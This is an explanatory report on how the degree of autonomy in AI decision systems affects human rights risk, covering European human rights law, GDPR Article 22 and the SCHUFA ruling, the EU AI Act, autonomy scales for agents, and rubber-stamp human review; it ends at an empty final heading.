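# How the degree of AI autonomy changes human rights risk

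## Human rights risk and how its size is judged

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without human involvement once people have delegated a task to it. In some courts, a program scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and a judge then decides on bail. A driverless car brakes, or fails to, without anyone making a decision at that moment. Human rights risk is the likelihood of harm to somebody's rights, weighed with how severe the harm would be. More autonomy could increase this risk by removing a person who might have noticed a mistake, or reduce it if that person was making more mistakes than the machine. Finding out which happens requires some agreement on what a human right is, who has to respect it, and when one risk is larger than another.

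### What a human right is, and whom it binds

Human rights, in the legal sense, are claims that every person has by birth and that states have written into international law. The leading statement of these rights is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a non-binding resolution that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948. Two treaties of 1966 set out the rights in more detail and bind the states that ratify them. The duties in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights apply from ratification, while the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires states to move towards full protection as their resources allow. In *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights*, Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues (2018) preferred this legal conception to the ethical principles then popular for AI, because the law has agreed norms and institutions that already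 apply them.

In Europe, the main human rights treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. It is the core treaty of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. A person who believes that a state has violated the Convention can complain to the European Court of Human Rights after exhausting the legal remedies in that state. The Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives officials guidance on how this applies to AI, starting from the position that existing treaties still apply whatever the technology. The Court ruled on facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) but has yet to address AI directly, so the *Handbook* relies on older principles. These include the principles that rights must be effective in practice as well as on paper, and that a state claiming a pioneer role in a new technology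 bears a special responsibility for striking the right balance between the technology's benefits and people's rights.

States must refrain from unjustified interference with people's rights and protect people from harm by others, including companies. *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC*, the chapter on the subject in the Council of Europe's handbook, explains that the European Convention on Human Rights and the European Social Charter, its counterpart for social rights, do not bind a business directly unless it carries out a public function. Nobody can take a private company to the Strasbourg court, but a victim may be able to bring a claim against the state for failing to regulate the company, or for failing to act on a risk that the authorities knew about or ought to have known about. For the state to be responsible, it is enough that it neglected reasonable measures that had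 a real prospect of changing the outcome.

Companies have a responsibility of their own under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. A business should avoid causing or contributing to harm, actively look for risks in its own operations (which the Principles call human rights due diligence), and help repair the harm it causes. The Principles are not legally binding, but national laws may bind the same company much more tightly.

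A police officer who makes an arrest based on a face match acts for the state, so the Convention applies to the arrest directly. A bank that refuses a loan and the operator of a driverless taxi are usually private, so human rights law applies to them indirectly, through the state's duty to regulate.

Several rights come up repeatedly in driving, policing and lending. An automated car puts the right to life at risk (Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights). A wrongful arrest affects the right to liberty (Article 5), which a state may restrict only on the grounds that the Article lists. If a court relies on a risk score, the right to a fair trial (Article 6) also applies, since each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case, and a defendant can hardly contest software that its maker protects as a trade secret. The right to private life (Article 8) covers the collection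 and processing of personal data, which all these systems depend on.

Discrimination can be direct, or it can be indirect, when a neutral-looking rule burdens one group without justification. A rule based on postcode, for instance, may have this effect if postcode stands in for ethnicity. Article 14 of the Convention forbids discrimination only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, which do not include a right to a loan. A protocol that 20 of the 46 states have ratified extends the ban to any right set out in law. A person treated unfairly by a lender may therefore have a stronger human rights case in one European country than in another.

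The sixth right is the right to an effective remedy (Article 13), which means access to a procedure, before a court or another independent body, that can deal with the substance of the complaint and give redress.

### Severity and likelihood

The UN's commentary on the Guiding Principles divides severity into three parts. Scale is how grave the harm is for the person who suffers it. Scope is how many people it reaches. Irremediable character is how limited the ability is to restore victims to their situation before the harm. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs.

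Human rights practice ranks risks mainly by severity, whereas an insurer would rank them by the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. According to the summary of Principle 24 in the Council of Europe's *Relevant non-binding instruments*, a company that cannot deal with everything at once should begin with the harms that are most severe or that it could not put right afterwards.

In an invented example, a city runs two AI systems. One handles parking permits and each year wrongly asks 500 of 10,000 applicants to resend a document, which takes each of them twenty minutes. The other compares faces from street cameras with police photographs. It runs 10,000 searches a year, and one of them leads officers to lock up the wrong person for five days. The permit error is five hundred times as frequent and takes up more of residents' time in total, about 167 hours against 120. Yet the false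 face match ranks far higher as a human rights risk, because five days in a cell are a grave and irreversible loss of liberty, and the person may also have lost a job, while resending a document is an annoyance that barely affects any right.

This rule is for deciding which harms to address first, but nobody has set how unlikely a grave harm must be before it ranks below a common, minor one. When two harms are about equally severe, the more likely one takes priority. Because scope is part of severity, a moderate harm can rank higher when a system repeats it across a whole population.

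Whether a harm can be remedied depends partly on institutions. A mistaken loan refusal is easy to reverse in principle, but only if the applicant learns of the mistake and finds someone able to correct it. The Council of Europe's handbook lists obstacles to remedy including opaque models, long supply chains, and people's ignorance that a system has affected their rights. Such obstacles can make a harm permanent even when it looks reversible.

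### Two kinds of error, and the baseline

A system that sorts people can make two kinds of error. In a false positive, it finds something that is not there, as when it matches an innocent man's face, marks a defendant who would have harmed nobody as dangerous, or marks an applicant who would have repaid as a likely defaulter. In a false negative, it misses something, as when a car's software fails to detect a pedestrian or a released defendant goes on to attack someone. The two errors usually hurt different people. In bail decisions, a false positive deprives a defendant of liberty and a false negative may endanger or kill a victim, and the state has duties to both people. Adjusting a system to make fewer errors of one kind generally leads it to make more of the other.

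For this reason, a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of human rights risk. Suppose that 1,000 defendants await trial and that 200 of them would commit a crime if released. Of the other 800, 600 belong to a majority group and 200 to a minority. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Judges alone | Judges with an AI risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Needlessly detained, majority group (of 600) | 190 | 90 |
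| Needlessly detained, minority group (of 200) | 60 | 70 |
| Released and then commit a crime (of 200) | 80 | 60 |

The score raises the share of cases the judges get right from 67% to 78%. On accuracy alone, releasing everybody would be better still, at 80%, but it would free all 200 future offenders, and few people would accept that. The score reduces both kinds of error overall, but it raises needless detention in the minority group from 30% to 35% while halving it in the majority. Liberty therefore improves overall, while equal treatment gets worse. Raso and colleagues gave this pattern as an example of how one system can improve a right for some people and damage the same right for others.

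The left-hand column of the table is the baseline, which shows what happens to people's rights under the arrangement that the AI system replaces, usually human decision-makers alone. The right-hand column cannot be interpreted without it. For example, if a minority group has seventy needless detentions with the AI system and had sixty with judges alone, the system added ten.

Raso and colleagues centred their 2018 method on the baseline because they thought much writing on AI blamed or credited the technology for conditions that predated it. The assessor first establishes how the field already affects human rights, for good and ill, including how well its existing complaint and oversight mechanisms work, and then identifies what changes when AI is introduced. If rights fare better than before, the effect of AI is positive, even if the field still does harm. Raso and colleagues traced the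 changes to the training data, the designers' choices, and unforeseen interactions with the surroundings, which may go undetected even after the system is running. They also thought the verdict would depend heavily on whether the old mechanisms of control and redress still worked with the new technology.

The method is sound, but the baseline is often the hardest part to measure. Nobody can know what a detained defendant would have done if released, so judges' false positives cannot be observed directly. Information about the AI system can be just as scarce because companies treat it as commercially sensitive, and Raso and colleagues had to make reasonable inferences from published material.

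Doing better than the baseline reduces risk but does not by itself make an interference with rights lawful. When a state restricts a right such as privacy, the restriction needs a clear basis in law, a legitimate aim, and proof of necessity, which includes choosing the least restrictive means. A surveillance tool that makes fewer mistakes than the officers it replaces could still fail that test.

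### The Framework Convention and HUDERIA

The Council of Europe also adopted a treaty specifically for AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The Council of Europe calls it the first international treaty on AI and human rights. Signing indicates an intention to join, but the duties begin only with ratification and entry into force. The European Parliament backed ratification by 455 votes to 101, as Newsbeast reported in *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. National governments approved it on 21 April 2026 in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), and the Union ratified the treaty on 15 May, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. In mid-June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe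 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no date for the treaty's entry into force for the Union. Albania had just signed, and Canada and Japan had signed in February 2025.

Parties to the treaty must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, repeat the assessment over a system's life, and keep remedies available for violations. They must also be able to ban or suspend uses that they consider incompatible with human rights. These duties cover public authorities and private firms acting on their behalf. For other private firms, each state may either apply the treaty's rules directly or take "other appropriate measures", which gives it wide discretion. The treaty does not cover national defence, and it largely exempts activities to protect national security.

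The drafters kept the treaty abstract. It requires measures to match the severity and probability of harm, but does not set fixed levels of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act. The legal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* argues that this abstraction need not weaken the obligations, because the treaty ties them to the whole body of human rights law. That may be legally correct, but it still leaves officials without a procedure for judging a particular system.

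HUDERIA is meant to fill that gap. It is a method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's AI committee adopted its general methodology at a meeting of 26–28 November 2024 (ICT4Peace, *HUDERIA*), and the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025) added more detailed material a year later. HUDERIA is voluntary guidance for public bodies and companies. It has no legal effect and, by its own account, sets no minimum standards.

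The first stage is a context-based risk analysis, a long list of questions about what the system is for, how its developers built it, and where and by whom it will be used. The answers bear on the scope, scale, probability and reversibility of harm, which are much the same elements as in the Guiding Principles, though in HUDERIA's questions "scale" often means geographical reach. The examples range in size from a legal-information chatbot at a local charity with 60 employees to a digital identity platform that controls access to social protection for over 50 million people. The chatbot counts as small, but it advises survivors of domestic violence about shelters, and a wrong answer there could be as grave as any error on the larger platform. Other questions concern patterns of discrimination in the sector, effects on children, and how long the consequences could last.

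HUDERIA also includes the baseline. Assessors should ask what else could meet the same need, with what risks, and what people would forgo if the system were never built. If the system replaces a human, technical or mixed arrangement, they should find out whether anyone has identified that arrangement's flaws, because the new system may reproduce them. The assessment covers the people around the system too, since the list of dangers includes operators who rely too much on the system's output.

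Assessments like these have already changed decisions. *When AI governs, who guards our rights?* (United Nations Development Programme, 2026) describes how Catalonia's data protection authority reviewed a system that uses medical images to predict how cancer patients will respond to chemotherapy. The training data came mostly from European hospitals, so the predictions might be less accurate for other patients. The remedies included broadening the data and telling doctors about the tool's limits. In Croatia, a school wanted to use a language model to personalise lessons based on pupils' grades, behaviour and, for those with disabilities, health data. The assessment found that six rights were at stake and that an inaccurate profile could mark a child as less able. The school considered safeguards, but judged that the possible harm still outweighed the benefit and decided not to go ahead.

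## Degrees of autonomy, and the point at which advice becomes a decision

To assess a system with a method like HUDERIA, officials need to know how much of each decision people still make. An organisation may call its system advisory because an employee signs off every result, which can be true on paper even if the employee has never changed one. A scale of autonomy makes such arrangements easier to compare, although some systems fit two of its levels at once. The EU's data protection law, its AI Act and British law set legal thresholds at different points on this scale.

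### Autonomy, capability and adaptiveness

The Council of Europe's handbook defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated tasks to it. People may supervise a system at any stage of its life. For example, a program that runs unsupervised may have gone through months of supervised testing, which lowers the risk of errors but leaves the program just as autonomous in use.

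Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose a system's autonomy separately from its capability, which is how well it performs a task. A highly capable program has little autonomy if its designers make it consult the user before every step, while a weak program can run unattended if its task is simple enough. Suppose two police forces buy the same face-matching software. At the first, a detective looks into each match before anyone acts. At the second, a match automatically locks a station gate with the person inside. The software makes the same mistakes for both forces, but at the second, a mistake confines someone before any officer has looked at the match.

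Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which for a program depends on the tools it can use. A program that can only operate a calculator has little agency even if it runs all day unsupervised, while one with access to email, files and a bank account has a lot even if it keeps stopping to ask. A human rights assessor needs to know both, because autonomy affects how long a mistake goes unnoticed and agency affects how much damage it can do.

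Adaptiveness is a system's ability to change its behaviour through contact with data, before or after people start using it. The Council of Europe's example is speech recognition that adjusts to one person's voice. Such a program may have very little autonomy, since it only types words that the speaker then reads. Conversely, a lending model that has not changed in two years may refuse loans with nobody involved. Adaptiveness creates a separate risk, because a system that keeps changing may no longer behave as it did in testing.

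### Five steps from advice to acting alone

Engineers have graded automation for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. At the lowest level a person does everything, and at the highest the computer acts without consulting anyone. Five levels are enough for comparing risks to human rights.

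| Step | What the system does | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Gives a score, match or recommendation | Makes the decision | A judge reads a risk score before a bail hearing |
| Waits for approval | Prepares a complete decision | Approves or rejects it before it takes effect | An official confirms a drafted benefit refusal |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces an action and carries it out after a set time | Can stop it within that time | A bank's software freezes an account at noon unless an employee objects |
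| Acts while watched | Acts at once | Watches and can step in | A driver supervises a car that steers itself |
| Acts alone | Acts at once | Neither decides nor watches the individual case | A website refuses a loan within seconds |

When a system advises or waits for approval, a human is in the loop, because nothing happens in a case until a person decides. When the system acts unless a person vetoes it, or acts while a person watches, the human is on the loop. When it acts alone, people are out of the loop and the system is fully autonomous. People may still audit it or hear complaints about it, but only after it has acted.

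Moving from approval to veto reverses what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose a benefits office's software proposes to stop 300 payments in a week, and the responsible official has time to read only 100 of the files. If the software waits for approval, the other 200 households keep their money until someone reads their files. If it acts unless the official objects, they lose the money without anyone having read their files. Overwork is therefore much more dangerous under a veto arrangement, at least where the software's mistakes cost people their income.

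In an emergency, more autonomy can lower the risk. A car that waited for its driver's approval before braking for a child would be more dangerous than one that braked at once. At higher levels of autonomy, people do less in each case. Whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on what the person would have done, and how quickly.

### What one number leaves out

*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) describes how Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens extended the older scale in 2000 to cover four types of function: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over each function to a different degree.

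Automating how information is gathered and analysed limits the choice left to the person who acts on it. In a police face search, cameras and software may gather and analyse the images automatically, while an officer decides whether to make an arrest and carries it out. On the five-step scale this is an advisory system. Yet the officer chooses only among the faces the software puts forward, and may have no way of knowing that a better match was ranked eleventh on a list that showed only ten.

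The level of autonomy assigned to a system also does not show whether a person can intervene in practice. Someone may watch the screen but have no authority to stop the process. Someone who can only switch off the whole system may hesitate to do so over one doubtful case, especially if thousands of other people depend on the service. Useful intervention usually requires a way to correct individual cases.

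Finally, a level of autonomy does not specify how much time a person has to intervene. Studies cited in Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control* (2019) found that people typically needed around 10 seconds to regain basic control of an automated car, and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 280 metres in 10 seconds and roughly a kilometre in 35. Wagner also cites the EU's border agency, which says a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. A bank employee with two days to object to a frozen account and a driver with two seconds to grab the wheel may both count as humans on the loop, but the driver has almost no chance of preventing harm.

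### Levels for software agents

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Feng and colleagues grade them on five levels according to the role left to the user, and illustrate every level with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and does most of it while the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any moment. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the work, asking for preferences and expertise along the way, and the user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take control. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when something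 such as a login page blocks it or an action needs a signature. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read a log of the agent's actions and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues call level 5 fully autonomous. Under the definitions used here, an observer who is following the log and can switch the agent off is on the loop, and the agent becomes fully autonomous only when nobody is following the log. The classification can therefore change when the user steps away.

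Other researchers number their levels differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one by Morris and colleagues in which a level 3 AI is an equal collaborator. Feng and colleagues put collaboration at level 2, and their level 3 agent leads the work. On the scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), a level 3 agent has full autonomy under some conditions and decides when to hand control back. A rule that banned "level 3 agents" from a public service would be unclear unless it named the scale.

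Companies sometimes test whether an agent can earn money on its own, and treat success as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that fails this test but succeeds as soon as a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that passes, because the click requires no thought and prevents nothing. Human approval lowers the risk to human rights only if the person sometimes withholds it.

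Feng and colleagues also propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that the certificate lapse when the agent's tools or surroundings change. An examiner would first run the agent without help, then add more human involvement in each round until the agent reached a set success rate. The test is practical, but it mixes the agent's skill with the autonomy its designers chose, which Feng and colleagues want to keep apart. An agent may fail the unaided round because it lacks the skill, or because its designers made it stop and ask. The test also measures how much human involvement the agent needs, whereas the people affected by its actions depend on how closely its user actually supervises it.

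### Systems that sit on two steps at once

Suppose an employer receives 800 applications for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 40 and invites six people to interview. The software only advises the recruiter on those 40 applicants, but it alone decides to reject the other 760, because nobody reads their files. The employer could truthfully report that a human chose everyone who got an interview. However, any discrimination in the ranking would fall mostly on people no human considered, and the recruiter would have no reason to notice it.

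Wagner describes a similar arrangement at Facebook, where human moderators judged content that users had complained about. Software chose which complaints the moderators saw, taking into account the number and subject of the complaints, how urgent the company considered the matter, and whether it came from a privileged source such as a judge. Anecdotal reports suggested that dozens of people had to complain before a moderator would look at an item, except in urgent cases such as child abuse material. Users could not find out whether any person had seen their complaint.

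A driverless car that can ask a remote assistant for help is harder to classify. The assistant might look at the car's camera images and confirm that it may drive around a broken-down lorry. The car waits for approval at that moment but acts alone for the rest of the journey. On Feng and colleagues' scale, this is level 4, with the assistant as approver. The car's software determines when to consult the assistant. If it detects that it cannot interpret a scene, the assistant can prevent a mistake by understanding the scene and answering correctly, but if it mistakes a flooded road for a wet one, nothing prompts it to ask. The discussion of driving returns to SAE's levels of driving automation, the industry's standard scale.

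The most important of these cases in law is the lender that nearly always follows a credit score. A clerk looks over the score and the application and makes the decision, so the system is formally advisory. But if the clerk has followed the score in 990 of the last 1,000 applications, the score seems to determine the outcome.

The agreement rate alone cannot establish this, though. If the score was wrong in 12 of those applications and the clerk's ten departures from it all corrected errors, the review is excellent, and the clerk agrees with the score so often because it is usually right. If the score was wrong in 150 applications and the clerk's ten departures were arbitrary, the agreement rate is still 99%, but the review is close to worthless. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing which scores were wrong, and for refused applicants that is as hard to find out as what a detained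 defendant would have done if released.

### Quasi-automation

Wagner uses the term quasi-automation for worthless human review, in which people serve as a rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated process. His three cases include Facebook moderators, who typically had a few seconds for each item, and amateur drivers of partly self-driving cars, who must be ready to take over but need longer to do so than an emergency allows.

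His third case concerns border police. Software combines airline passenger records with social media data to estimate how likely each traveller is to belong to some group of criminals. Officers set the probability that triggers a search. In theory, they remain free to ignore the result for any traveller. Wagner considers it highly unlikely that they do so, partly because each search also tests the software, and even searching an innocent traveller helps to calibrate it. Officers can later help to improve the software, but this does not benefit the traveller they have just searched. The evidence is thin, since Wagner relies on conversations with people who know the practice and has no count of how often officers ignore a result.

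He offers seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. The process is more likely to be quasi-automated if:

- the person has little time for each case;
- the person lacks the qualifications for the task;
- the person bears a great deal of legal liability if something goes wrong;
- the person gets little support with stressful or tiring work;
- the person must adapt to the system, when designers could have fitted the system to the person;
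- the person cannot see all the relevant information;
- the person lacks the authority to change the outcome, or hardly ever uses it.

Wagner includes the criterion about liability because an organisation that loads liability onto an employee with little control may be keeping that employee mainly to take the blame. The other criteria are close to the conditions of effective review. They have no thresholds, so they cannot settle whether 12 seconds is enough, and the criterion about rarely changing the outcome has the same weakness as the agreement rate. Yet an inspector can check most of them by visiting the office and finding out how many cases each employee handles in a day, what appears on the screen, and what happens to an employee who disagrees.

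The main danger Wagner sees for human rights is legal. Many rules for automated decisions apply only if no human takes part. An organisation that adds a person to rubber-stamp decisions may therefore avoid those rules, and the people affected may lose the protections while receiving the same decisions as before.

### "Solely" automated decisions in European data protection law

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that,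 although the article is framed as a right, it works as a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may take a solely automated decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their view, and contest the decision.

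The article's reach therefore depends heavily on the word "solely". Read literally, the word would let any organisation avoid the article by having an employee press a button. Europe's data protection authorities closed this loophole in their joint guidelines, which count human involvement only if it is meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider information besides the system's output. On the five-step scale, this puts systems with nominal review in the same legal category as systems that act alone.

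Levitina finds two weaknesses in this arrangement. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for providing meaningful review but sets no standards for the reviewers, such as their training or performance. Also, an organisation that believes its review is meaningful may conclude that it need not tell people about the automation, and people who do not know that a machine was involved are unlikely to discover that the review was a formality.

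### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law and is separate from the human rights court in Strasbourg, ruled on the meaning of Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a private German company that gives lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. To calculate a score, it places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has.

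In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and broadly how it was calculated, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ sued the authority in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the matter to the CJEU.

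The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its scoring, and the lender would have a duty to explain but could not fulfil it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

The CJEU held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision. Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, which was clearly automated. The score also had significant effects, since a poor one led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The Court also accepted the Wiesbaden court's point about the gap.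 It ruled that a credit agency takes an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

Under this ruling, whether a score is a decision depends on how the people who receive it use it. If SCHUFA ran the same software for two banks, its score would be a decision at a bank that almost always followed it and advice at a bank that treated it as one consideration among several. This test fits the facts better than the company's description of itself as an adviser. It also makes a scoring company's legal position depend on conduct that the company does not control and may not be able to see.

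The ruling leaves open how strongly a lender must draw on a score and sets no percentage. The Court took the facts about German lending from the Wiesbaden court without examining how often banks departed from the score or whether they were right to. How often a bank follows the score does not reliably show whether it reviewed the files, because a bank that reviewed each one carefully would still usually follow accurate scores. The ruling also does not apply directly to police forces and criminal courts, whose handling of personal data in criminal cases falls under a separate EU directive.

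### Changes to Article 22, and the British rule

As of November 2026, Article 22 still stands as the EU adopted it in 2016, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that an organisation can rely on contractual necessity even if a person could have made the decision instead. This would make it easier for a bank to fully automate its lending decisions, although applicants would keep the right to human intervention.

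The AI part of the package became law in the summer of 2026, but its changes to the GDPR are still a proposal. National governments agreed their negotiating position on the data protection part on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin only once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

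The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

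Parliament thus wrote into statute a test that in the EU comes from guidelines, but it also relaxed the prohibition. British organisations may now automate significant decisions in most circumstances, as long as they tell the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Strict limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A human is therefore more likely to become involved in a British loan application after the decision than before it. This protects applicants who complain but does little for those who accept a mistaken refusal as correct.

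### The EU AI Act: oversight as a duty

The AI Act of 2024, by contrast, normally classifies a system as high-risk based on its purpose. High-risk systems face the Act's strictest requirements short of outright bans. One way a system enters this class is if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including credit, policing, employment and the courts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement does not alter a system's purpose and so cannot by itself take a system out of the class.

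Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that do not materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, a system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the Commission interprets narrowly.

| Condition | A system that could qualify | A system that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Scores or ranks material, or marks it as "less useful" |
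| Improves finished human work | Points out contradictions in a completed decision | Offers a substantially different solution |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | Compares completed eligibility checks for quality control | Proposes outcomes in live cases |
| Prepares for an assessment | Shows an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommends an outcome in the case at hand |

The Commission addresses when advice becomes a decision in the condition about preparation. A system that supplies general information to an official is only preparing for the decision. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case plays, in the Commission's view, a decisive role, even if the official makes the final choice. A ranking of job applicants therefore could not qualify as a narrow procedural task. Developers cannot avoid this treatment by splitting a system into harmless-looking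 modules, because the Commission assesses modules that jointly influence a decision, including linked AI agents, as one system.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption never applies to it. Profiling includes evaluating somebody's reliability, economic situation or likely behaviour, so it covers scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan or commit another crime. If a bank's clerk studies every file carefully and often departs from the score, the bank's decisions are not solely automated. Article 22 of the GDPR then does not cover them, but the scoring system is still high-risk under the AI Act.

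Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), overseers must know what the system can and cannot do, and must guard against automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. They must also be able to interpret the output, set it aside when it is wrong, and shut the system down. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. These duties correspond to several of Wagner's criteria, although the article sets no minimum time per case. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, notes that an inspector can check whether somebody received the training and the job title but can hardly tell whether that person would catch an error.

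None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety certification, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Commission's guidelines are a draft, published in May 2026 and open to public comment until 23 July, and even a final version would not bind the courts. Until December 2027, a European who suspects that a bank's reviewer simply approves the software's recommendations will have to rely mainly on Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling.

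## The argument that a human decision-maker lowers the risk

Article 22 of the GDPR requires meaningful human review, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires trained overseers. Both requirements rest on the assumption that a person's involvement makes harm less likely. The Framework Convention reflects the same assumption. According to the Council of Europe's handbook, the convention's explanatory report says that people need human review, before or after the decision, when an AI system takes or substantially informs a decision affecting their human rights. The assumption is reasonable, but it combines six claims that each need their own evidence.

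### Six premises

| Premise | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|
| The system makes mistakes | A check against known outcomes finds almost none |
| A person can notice them | Reviewers approve mistakes that testers have planted as readily as correct results |
| The person can and will override the system | Reviewers see a mistake and let it through, because they lack authority or fear the consequences |
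| Overrides remove more mistakes than they add | Decisions are wrong more often with review than without it |
| The affected person gets a hearing and reasons | People learn of a decision too late to contest it, or never learn the grounds for it |
| Human pace limits how many people a fault harms before someone finds it | The fault harms as many people in an office with reviewers, or waiting for a decision does more harm than the fault |

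Human review makes decisions more accurate only if the system makes errors, a reviewer notices them and acts, and the overrides do more good than harm. A hearing and a slower pace could protect people even where review doesn't improve accuracy. All six premises concern consequences, so they are separate from the argument that some decisions need a human out of respect for the person affected, however accurate the machine is.

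The argument compares a system that a person reviews with the same system running alone, but the baseline is the process the system replaced. Suppose staff at a benefits office used to get 15% of cases wrong, and software gets 10% wrong alone and 8% wrong with human review. Review is worth having, but most of the improvement came from the software.

### Noticing mistakes and acting on them

Any system that estimates an answer from data will sometimes be wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper about fields where errors have serious consequences and people have to check AI output, adds that a system that answers consistently can avoid all mistakes only if it is allowed to decline to answer.

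A system can get the facts of a case wrong, for instance by attaching one man's wage record to another man with the same name. A clerk with the file open has a fair chance of spotting that mistake. The system can also get the facts right and apply a bad rule to them. If the office's manual contains the same rule, the clerk will approve the results.

A person usually needs information that the system lacked in order to notice its mistakes. A clerk who sees only a credit score and the data behind it can do little more than repeat the calculation, but one who can telephone the applicant may learn that a missed payment was the bank's own error. Such information helped at a child welfare hotline in the United States, where software displayed some miscalculated risk scores. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the call workers did not follow these scores blindly and drew on other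 information about the families, although many overrides needed a supervisor's approval. People did worse in an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). On questions where an AI model had low confidence, 61% of participants adopted its suggestion when it was wrong.

A reviewer who notices a mistake must also act on it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in the main US food assistance programme, treats the two steps separately. Software flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and a reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors it flags, so the office corrects 64% of detectable errors (0.8 × 0.8). If either figure drops to 60%, the office corrects only 48%. In the simulation, 21 jurisdictions met their error target through this kind of review alone when one of the steps worked perfectly, and 17 did when that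 step worked 60% of the time. The results were the same whichever step was varied. The percentages are assumptions, not measurements, but the same arithmetic applies where one person both notices and corrects errors.

Office procedures can unintentionally discourage overrides. If an override requires a written justification and a manager's signature, while approval takes one click, a reviewer with sixty cases to finish by five o'clock will approve many despite having doubts.

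### The arithmetic of overrides

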